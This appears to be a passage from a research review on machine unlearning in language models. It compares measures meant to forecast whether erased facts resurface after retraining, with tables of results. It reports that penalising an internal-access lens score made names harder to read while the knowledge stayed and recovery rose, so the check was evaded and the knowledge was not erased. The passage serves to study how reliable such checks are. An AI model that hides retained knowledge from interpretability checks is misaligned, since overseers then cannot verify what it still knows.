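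Predictions for single facts were close to chance, which is a score of 0.5. The J-Access analysis specified in advance scored 0.504, and the answer's probability before retraining scored slightly higher, at 0.582. Adding J-Access to the output measures improved their combined score by only 0.0002.

Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route the model uses to retrieve many facts, instead of erasing each fact. Retraining on a few authors would then reopen the route for the others, and the traces of any one fact would be a poor predictor of whether that fact returns. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that questions about other people's names could restore forgotten names. But measurement noise could also explain the result, since small differences in wording may affect whether a single answer crosses the recovery threshold.

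### Training against the measurement

If J-Access measured retained knowledge itself, training a model to lower it should make recovery harder. Song and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on J-Access to the unlearning procedure, running each setting with three random seeds. They compared the results with models unlearned by other methods, including GradDiff and IdkDPO. GradDiff raises the error on facts to be forgotten while training on facts to be kept, and IdkDPO trains the model to prefer answering "I don't know".

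| Unlearned model | J-Access | Depth score | Facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Moderate penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| GradDiff, high depth | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| GradDiff, low depth | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 2.0% |

The penalty lowered J-Access, but the models then recovered more facts. Training had apparently made the names harder to read with the lens but had not removed the knowledge behind them. The penalty also reduced the models' general ability, from 0.53 to 0.47 on the benchmark.

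Song and colleagues contrast this with the depth score, which was high in models that recovered little and low in those that recovered a lot. The comparison is encouraging, but it relies on a few groups that they selected for especially high or low depth, and J-Access also separated those groups correctly. And the depth score stayed nearly constant when the penalty raised recovery by more than a third.

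Intermediate depth scores are especially hard to interpret. IdkDPO had a depth of 0.81 and recovered 2% of the facts, while the models with a moderate penalty had a depth of 0.78 and recovered 35%. Lee, Kim and Jo propose counting a model as having erased the facts if its depth is above 0.77. If that boundary applies here, the models with a moderate penalty would count as having erased the facts, even though they recovered 35% of them.

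Weight distance worked better as a training target, since Siddiqui and colleagues reduced recovery by increasing it. However, their experiments used image classifiers, and nobody has run the same test on both weight distance and J-Access.

### Comparing the predictors

In the table, a measure was tested prospectively if researchers recorded it before retraining and then checked how well it forecast recovery.

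| Predictor | Main result | Tested prospectively? | Models or single facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output score | Models at 0.0% recovered either fully or hardly at all (Xu and colleagues); 0.58 for single facts, with 0.5 as chance (Song and colleagues) | For single facts; only example comparisons for models | Both |
| Internal access (J-Access) | Correlations of −0.70 with steps and +0.35 with extent; 0.50 for single facts (Song and colleagues) | Yes | Both |
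| Deletion depth | High in selected models that recovered little, but missed the effect of the J-Access penalty (Song and colleagues) | No | Models; scores exist for single facts, but without a recovery test |
| Weight distance | Methods that moved the weights further usually allowed less recovery (Siddiqui and colleagues) | Partly, by designing new methods to increase it | Unlearning methods, not single images |

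These results do not establish a ranking, because the studies used different models, data and definitions of recovery. J-Access has the best prospective evidence, but only for comparing whole models. Deletion depth is better at detecting whether a model knows a set of facts, so it may be the stronger candidate for forecasting recovery. It still needs to be tested on models that were not selected for their scores.

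No comparable test exists for passive decay. Luo et al. and Zhou came closest. They measured relearning at several points during continued training but did not use internal measures to forecast it. O'Neill et al. did not check whether the lost facts that had kept the most log-probability were the easiest to relearn.

To test this directly, researchers would save many checkpoints along one plateau and record all four measures at each. Before retraining any checkpoint, they would predict the order in which the checkpoints will relearn the behavior. They would also need a matched control. Testing several unrelated behaviors would help too, because a measure that works only when the lost facts share a block could predict recovery in unlearned models but not here.
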